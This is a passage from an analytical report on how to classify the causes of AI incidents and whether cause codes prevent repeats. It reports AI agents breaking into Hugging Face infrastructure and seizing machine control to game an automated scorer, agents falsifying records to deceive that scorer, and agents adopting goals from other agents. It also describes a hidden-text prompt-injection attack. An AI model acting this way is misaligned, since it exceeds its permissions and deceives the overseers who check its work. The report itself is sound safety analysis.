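Knowing the aim also helps an analyst find related incidents. OpenAI's report describes an agent told to publish a post with a particular time on a mock social network. The site had no function for setting the time, so the agent took control of the machine and changed the time there, and training rewarded the result. In the Hugging Face attack, other agents used forbidden methods when they could not complete a task as intended. A search for rewards given regardless of method would connect the two cases, but a search by software cause code would not, because they share no faulty component.

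Computer security investigators already ask what an intruder wanted, but a company cannot retrain a human intruder, whereas a developer can change what its agents learn to pursue. OpenAI is doing this by extending its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and give credit for stopping safely when the task is broken. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. "Intruder" would be a correct code for the agents at Hugging Face, but it would not lead anyone to these remedies.

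A stronger objection is that the agents' aims don't matter if containment is good. The July repair may have failed only because it was narrow. OpenAI has since removed the affected service from the test environment and restricted network access at several levels, and these measures might hold whatever the agents attempt. But containment suits a test better than a product, because a customer's agent often needs the internet, other people's software and sometimes other agents, and each is a possible route to harm.

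OpenAI's experiments also complicate the case for alignment codes. The agents in the incident lacked the standing instructions and control software that the company uses in its products. When OpenAI added these to the same kind of test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some conditions. An engineer could fairly call their absence a configuration issue, since they can be added without retraining the models. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on an evaluation it created after the incident. If the result holds up, a change of settings can reduce behaviour that an analyst would also code as a specification failure.

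The incident is better evidence for alignment codes in general than for these three. All three apply to the break-in, so an analyst can't tell from the labels alone which part of the training or monitoring to change. OpenAI's four patterns are more useful for this because they are narrower. "Adopts goals from other agents" identifies a behaviour that a developer can test for, while "robustness" could just as easily apply to a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian.

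OpenAI now seems to need such labels in its daily work. It acknowledges in its technical report that agents' behaviour does not always fit neatly into traditional categories of safety or security incident. The company is therefore drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Staff saw both in late May and June, when they had no such rule. It is uncertain whether a rule would have changed their decision, but a code used only in final reports could not have helped them.

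Investigators need unusually good evidence to use these codes. METR inferred the agents' aims largely from their written reasoning. At least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, contained records the agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and where agents explained their reasons, they aimed to deceive the automated scorer, not people. More capable agents might falsify records to deceive investigators. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems that it said were often unreliable.

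### Whether the developers' choice of cases distorts the result

The developers wrote up these incidents themselves, and they might have published only those with an interesting cause or a satisfying repair. Anthropic said that it does not typically share this level of technical detail about its infrastructure. A scheme that works on the published incidents could fail on the rest.

The developers had less choice about which incidents to explain than this suggests. Users had already noticed the decline in Claude's answers, Grok's digressions and GPT-4o's flattery. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents. The developers seem to have explained them in large part because the incidents had drawn public attention, which favours visible incidents. Three of the four involved visibly bad output, which was much rarer among the severe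 generative-AI incidents at Microsoft.

It is hard to say which way this selection biases the comparison. A fair sample of company tickets like Microsoft's would make specification, robustness and assurance look less useful than they do here. But companies may also have unpublicized incidents in which a model misbehaves during training. OpenAI's August report disclosed that, in May, agents in an unrelated research task had used Hugging Face accounts that were not theirs. A fair sample of such cases could make the three categories look more useful. Four incidents cannot show how often either kind of code is needed, but one genuine example is enough to show that the software list has no place for a flawed reward.

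The developers had much more control over what they said about each incident. Anthropic insisted in its post that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and attributed the problems to infrastructure bugs alone. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit but did not explain how it happened. OpenAI described the break-in as an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare and unexpected combination of events. Each account may be accurate, but each names a cause that reflects less badly on the company than some alternatives.

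Missing evidence is most likely to affect the coding of organisational causes. OpenAI's technical report is 37 pages long (Fortune, 2026), but by its own account it concentrates on technical lessons, and a separate review of how staff respond to alignment incidents is still under way. The report does not explain why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. If this evidence were public, the organisational codes in the table would probably be longer and more specific, and the case for relying on technical categories alone would be even weaker.

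METR's investigation is the only independent check on any of the four accounts, but OpenAI set the dates METR could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days on site, could not run the research model themselves, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They stood by their conclusions but acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced their editorial judgement.

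Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations of both questions, which it says could take weeks or months. METR's findings support the claim that the agents were trying to fool the scorer. The specification code is based on the claim that flawed rewards in training taught the agents to behave this way, and only OpenAI's analysis supports that claim.

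## Whether a cause code helps prevent a repeat

Most of the changes that Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI made after the four incidents fit at least one cause code. This does not show that the codes are useful, because an analyst who already knows the remedy can easily find a code to match it. A code helps prevent a repeat only if it leads someone to an effective corrective action that they would otherwise have missed or delayed.

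### The case for three broad categories

Each of the three categories suggests a type of remedy. Specification failures need a better objective, robustness failures need training and testing on unusual inputs, and assurance failures need better monitoring and control. Much of what OpenAI did after the flattery incident and the break-in at Hugging Face was of these types.

The categories have also lasted. DeepMind's researchers completed the list in 2018, years before companies deployed agents that use tools, and it still covers an agent that attacks another company to fool an automated scorer. To compare incidents from 2018 and 2026, an analyst needs codes that apply to both, and a list of particular methods or components would have gone out of date.

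Nobody seems to have defended the three categories at length as guides to corrective action, though Arnold and Toner come closest.

The strongest argument for broad codes may come from the purpose of the AI Incident Database. McGregor founded it because he believed people can avoid repeating AI failures only if they know about past ones, and he wanted people to use it to find out what can go wrong when they deploy a given system. He had in mind repeats at other companies with different software, where the first company's patch would be useless. A team about to install speech recognition in a noisy hospital ward could learn from earlier robustness failures to test it there first, even if the systems that failed were otherwise unlike its own.

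### Who would make the change

Critics can reply that the three families of remedies are research programmes, which are too broad to serve as corrective actions. A corrective action has to be specific enough to check, which "improve robustness" is not, and somebody has to be responsible for it. For the translation service with the mistyped threshold, the action might be to reject any threshold below 0.50 unless a second engineer approves it.

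Chen and colleagues describe a repair at Microsoft for hidden text, meaning characters that are invisible on screen but that a language model can still read. An attacker could use them to change the model's response. Because the engineers knew the mechanism, they could write a short function that deletes those characters from each request, and they didn't have to retrain anything. A coder with only the three categories would probably record a robustness failure, and a researcher might take that label as a reason to train the model to resist hidden text.

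A broad label can also point to a remedy that the investigator cannot carry out. Hoffmann gives the example of an insurer whose customer-service chatbot runs on an OpenAI model. The insurer cannot change the model's objective or its original training data. It could check what customers type, limit the topics the chatbot covers, or pass difficult questions to staff, but the label "robustness" does not indicate which of these would help.

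Hoffmann writes that "purely technical approaches will fall short," especially against integration harms and failures of human oversight. Security practices may reduce misuse and attacks, but they would not have given Starbucks's staff predictable hours. For integration harms, she recommends that a company assess a system's likely effects before adopting it and consult the people affected.

She also recommends complaint procedures in which a person reviews the AI's decision. In Arkansas, people kept complaining about the home-care algorithm, but neither the state agency nor its supplier found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect it. A complaint procedure would not prevent the next miscalculation, but it could shorten the time that people live with the result.

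Her mechanisms don't always lead to a known remedy either. She reports that features meant to explain an AI's output have sometimes made its supervisors' biases worse, and that people who knew more about AI sometimes distrusted its advice so much that their decisions became less accurate. An investigator who records "failure of human oversight" may therefore have correctly located the problem and still not know what to change.

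A cause code is of little use if nobody investigates or acts on it. *Breaking the Cycle of Recurring Failures* (2024), a study of old banking systems, describes a workflow in which staff log and categorise incidents without thoroughly investigating their causes. The paper attributes this to fragmented ownership, where no single team is responsible for the whole system. Its data include three incidents in which storage ran out, and two each from slow database queries, deadlocks (programs stuck waiting for each other) and failed backups.

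### Why public databases seldom reach the cause

In *Why We Need to Know More*, a conference poster that preceded a 2023 paper of the same name, Turri and Dzombak write that the causes of AI failures are still hard to pin down and that incidents continue to occur. They compare the AIID with two other public collections and find that such databases tend to record an incident's location and sector but omit critical information about causes, impacts and responses.

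They distinguish an incident's observable characteristics from the underlying factors that produced it, and they want databases to record both. Classifications that rely too heavily on observable characteristics make the underlying factors hard to find. Pilots, mechanics and others have confidentially submitted more than a million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which records observable characteristics in enough detail that analysts can work back to underlying factors. For AI, that detail might include a system's inputs and outputs, its training data, and a dated record of each change or retraining.

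Their most serious point for designers of cause codes is that AI failures tend to be specific to one system and its setting. In older industries, the same faulty part often appears in many machines, so every operator can learn from that part's code what to replace. Two robustness failures in different AI systems may share no replaceable part. AI failures are less specific now that many products run on the same few language models, since a fault in one model or its servers can affect thousands of customers. In those cases, the model's name and version may be more useful than any of the three categories.

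Inferring causes from observable characteristics was difficult with the early databases, and Turri (2026) still listed this difficulty in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a presentation to a workshop of the US standards agency NIST. She suggested a mandatory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers.

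Voluntary disclosure has produced little information. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied the 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the AIID held in March 2025. In 2023, the AIID's editors began tagging public responses from the developers and deployers involved, partly in the hope of learning technical details. Only 5.8% of new incidents since then had such a response.

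Richards and colleagues found that many incidents drew few or no formal responses even when a large technology company had both built and deployed the system. Demand for legislation was greatest for incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes. The corrective action for these incidents may be a new law, and legislators can write one without knowing whether the software had a specification or a robustness failure.

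Richards and colleagues conclude that the AIID falls short of its original aim of technical learning, though they value it as a record of how society responds to harm. They accept that some outsiders have learned a great deal from public evidence. Macrae, for example, identified 24 sources of risk in the Tempe crash, but he could draw on official investigations, which most incidents never receive.

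Companies have better evidence about their incidents than the databases do, but outsiders may not benefit from it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share what they find. It says that with inside evidence, an investigator could learn, for example, whether the instructions given to human raters had biased the feedback used to train a model. An outside coder might correctly call such a bias a specification failure, but only an insider would know that the instructions needed rewriting.

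### How Microsoft's engineers ended incidents

Of the severe generative-AI incidents at Microsoft that Chen and colleagues studied, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. At first sight, an incident's cause seems to have little to do with its remedy. The full list of mitigations shows what engineers did instead.

| Mitigation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-hoc fix | 22.4% | Blocking a malicious user and enforcing a limit on batch size |
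| Self-recovery | 19.7% | The service recovers by retrying automatically |
| Rollback | 15.2% | Returning to an earlier version of the code or settings |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% | Raising a time limit |
| Infrastructure fix | 12.1% | Adding capacity, restarting a component or moving traffic |
| External fix | 10.0% | A customer rewrites a prompt |
| Code fix | 7.6% | Deleting hidden characters from requests |

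Engineers on call choose the fastest mitigation available. A code fix is slow because somebody has to design, test and release it. If a new release contains a bug, engineers can restore the previous one in the meantime. Chen and colleagues would count that incident under "rollback" even if a programmer corrected the bug a week later.

*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) lists the standard stages of a cloud incident, ending with mitigation, which returns the system to normal operation. Preventing a repeat is separate work and may begin only afterwards. Chen and colleagues did not track whether incidents recurred, so their figures cannot show whether cause codes prevent repeats.

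The two percentages are also separate totals. Engineers ended about 35% of the code-bug incidents with a code fix if every code fix addressed a code bug, and a smaller share if some addressed other causes.

Staff often have to mitigate an incident before anyone knows its cause. IQT, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, warns in its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. It therefore wants organisations to prepare a short-term containment plan before they deploy a system, so that staff know what to do with it during those weeks.

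A precise cause can still speed up the response when staff recognise it at once. At Microsoft, engineers ended incidents sooner when they had a troubleshooting guide. For example, an alert about expired secret keys linked to a guide, so the engineers knew what to replace. But companies mostly write guides for problems they have seen before, and those may be easier to solve anyway.

Cause codes probably matter most after ad-hoc fixes and self-recovery, the two most common mitigations. Together these ended 42.1% of the incidents, and neither requires anyone to find the cause. The pressure to investigate falls once the service is working again. Requiring a cause code before anyone can close an incident could prompt engineers to look for the cause, provided that they may not enter "unknown".

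### What happened after the fixes

In their study of 156 incidents, Ranganathan and colleagues link causes to actions and then to outcomes, and they present four selected patterns.

| Cause | Action | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines, or broken links between machines that work together | Restart them and move work to healthy ones | Faster recovery; fewer knock-on failures |
| Wrong or missing headers, the labels attached to requests | Standardise headers and check them before release | Fewer server errors during deployments |
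| Timeouts on long requests | Send the answer in pieces as the model produces it; limit the queue | Fewer timeouts; more successful requests |
| Badly balanced traffic | Route traffic automatically; separate high-priority customers | Fewer refused requests; smaller impact |

The causes in this table are narrower than the team's four codes. Engineers could choose to send long answers in pieces because they knew that connections were timing out while the model was still working. They could not have chosen this fix from the code alone, which was "inference engine failure" for 60% of the incidents.

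The study compares results before and after two of these actions. After engineers moved traffic to another region or endpoint, a larger share of valid requests succeeded and incidents ended sooner. After the action against timeouts, the share of one customer's requests that ended in a timeout error fell 83%, from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. Ranganathan and colleagues excluded maintenance periods and checked that no other repair or increase in capacity overlapped with the change. They say other customers saw similar improvements, but they don't publish the figures.

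This evidence suggests that the action worked, but the paper describes it only as directional. The comparison covers one selected customer over only two months, with no similar customer that went without the change. Both months also fall before the main study period, April to June 2025, when timeouts still accounted for roughly 38 of the 156 incidents. The change may not have reached every customer, or many timeouts may have had a different cause, such as overloaded hardware.

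The result is even weaker evidence for the coding scheme. Ranganathan and colleagues say their list of causes guided these actions, but they had no comparable team that worked without one. Engineers who kept seeing timeouts might have made the same change anyway.

In 75 of the 156 incidents (48%), the engineers only monitored the service, usually because the problem was temporary or corrected itself. The study does not report how many of these problems came back.

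### How to count repeats

A recurrence rate is the share of incidents in a collection that repeat an earlier one. Deciding what counts as a repeat is difficult. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022), based on more than 2,000 investigations, requires a similar symptom, root cause and resolution. An analyst with only a list of codes might instead count every incident that has the same code as an earlier one.

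With that rule and one code per incident, the first incident under each code is new and all the others are repeats. If a collection has N incidents and analysts have used K different codes, then:

recurrence rate = (N − K) / N

Suppose a company has 60 incidents in a year and codes them under three different schemes. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Scheme | Codes used | Repeats | Recurrence rate |
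|---|---|---|---|
| Specification, robustness and assurance | 3 | 57 | 95% |
| A list of software causes | 12 | 48 | 80% |
| Narrow codes for particular faults | 48 | 12 | 20% |

Every row covers the same incidents, so only the number of codes in use changes the rate. A manager would therefore be mistaken to conclude from the first row alone that the company never learns from its mistakes, or from the last alone that nearly every failure was new.

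Whether a real incident has a precedent also depends on how close a match the analyst requires. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored how closely each new incident matched past ones. Only 18.8% had a match above 0.8, and 10.7% had no match that reached 0.2. An analyst would therefore find a precedent for about 19% of incidents using the higher threshold and about 89% using the lower one.

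*Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) found that 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days, and one reason it gives is that engineers had not resolved the cause the first time. Some of those repeats probably happened before anyone had finished a corrective action. They are evidence that the company acted slowly, not that the action failed, so a fair test of the action starts on the day it takes effect.

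Analysts learn more by checking whether the specific event an action was meant to prevent has happened again than by checking whether a code recurs. They should also allow for the number of opportunities the event had to happen. Suppose that six wrong settings reached the translation service's users in 300 changes, and that after the company introduced a check, three did in the next 300. The rate halved, but nine cases are too few to be strong evidence that the check worked. If it had no effect, each of the nine would be equally likely to fall in either period, and at least six would fall in the first about 25% of the time.

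Narrow codes make this problem worse because each one covers few incidents. Broad codes have larger counts, but they include incidents that the action could not have affected. If the company had 100 specification failures, broadly defined, before the check and 97 after it, the improvement would be easy to miss. A company could record narrow codes grouped under broader ones, and test an action at the narrowest level that has enough cases.

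Engineers may not benefit from records of past incidents. In the 2,000 investigations, repeat incidents persisted quarter after quarter. They were about as severe as new incidents and took about as long to resolve, even though engineers had already solved a similar problem. Perhaps the engineers could not find the earlier record, or the same repair took as long the second time.

### Whether anyone has tested a coding scheme

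A direct test would measure how often incidents recur before and after an organisation adopts a coding scheme, ideally compared with a similar organisation that does not. Such studies are hard to find in AI, software or aviation. Without them, claims that any of these schemes prevents repeats rest on plausible reasoning and individual examples.

The closest case is a radiation treatment department described in *Incident Learning and Failure-Mode-and-Effects-Analysis Guided Safety Initiatives in Radiation Medicine*. Its staff reported incidents through a database and, until 2010, chose the cause from a drop-down list of typical ones. Reviews attributed the overwhelming majority of incidents to a handful of causes. An independent review then found that staff had picked these causes because they had not considered deeper issues. The department had been directing its changes at the wrong problems,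 "rendering our reporting system ineffective".

The department replaced the list with a more structured scheme, which first records the effect on the patient and then maps it to the underlying conditions and processes. The old list seems to have given staff an easy answer and discouraged further questions, which is a clear warning about short lists. But this is the department's own explanation for the change, and a judgement that fixes were misdirected does not measure how many repeats the new scheme prevented.

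In hospitals, too, finding the right cause is not enough to prevent a repeat. Most health systems require staff to carry out a structured investigation, called a root cause analysis, after a serious adverse event. Yet *Hospital managers’ experiences of conducting a root cause analysis* cites a study by Kellogg and colleagues which found that most of the proposed solutions were weak and unlikely to prevent future mistakes. Safety specialists usually call an action weak if it relies on people's memory, as reminders and training do, and strong if it makes the mistake physically difficult.

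*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) applied a similar test to investigations at 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong, and graded each recommendation as strong, medium or weak. AI companies could do the same. If an engineer mistyped a threshold, a company could email its engineers asking them to be careful, or add an automatic check that rejects the value. Both actions would address the cause "configuration", but only the check would be likely to stop the next error. A database that stored the cause without the action would not show which one the company had chosen.

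Even in medicine, researchers still question whether these investigations prevent recurrence and whether the method can cope with the complexity of health systems, according to *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*.

### One root cause or several

A deeper objection is that no incident has a single root cause, so a code that names one is misleading however precise it is. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis*, a study of surgical incidents at a Scottish teaching hospital, defines a root cause in the usual way, as the element that, if corrected, would prevent similar incidents, and adds that errors generally have many factors.

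The two statements are hard to reconcile in a case like the Tempe crash. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. A second operator, Volvo's braking system, or software that kept a record of the pedestrian's path might also have prevented it. The lack of each fits the definition of a root cause. An investigator who records only one may choose the one that was easiest to change or least embarrassing.

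Both Microsoft studies allow only one cause per incident, and both choose it based more on how engineers wrote up the incident than on what would prevent a repeat. An alternative is to record several causes. Hoffmann allows several mechanisms of harm per incident, so her totals add up to more than the number of incidents.

Recording several causes for each incident means analysts don't have to choose one, but it makes repeats harder to count. Suppose the company with 60 incidents adds "operational process" to every one. Under the simple rule, every incident after the first would count as a repeat (59 out of 60, or 98%), even if the company also used 48 narrow codes. Analysts would have to count repeats separately for each code, or count a repeat only when several codes match.

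A list of codes also does not show how causes combined. For Anthropic's misrouted requests, two codes would record the routing fault and the later traffic change, but not that the change made the fault much worse. Investigators who use CAST look for such connections, and a short written account conveys them better than more codes would.

Recording more cause codes does not necessarily lead to more corrective action. An investigator can list ten contributing causes without anyone correcting any of them. One remedy is for the company to link each corrective action to the code for the cause it addresses, and to record who is responsible for the action, when it took effect, and what event would show that it had failed. Analysts could then see which causes had no action, whether by decision or neglect.

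For example, OpenAI could keep such a record of each repair it made after the Hugging Face break-in. If agents escaped again through a different flaw, the company could see which repairs had failed. Outside coders could seldom do this, because companies rarely publish when a change took effect or who was responsible for it.
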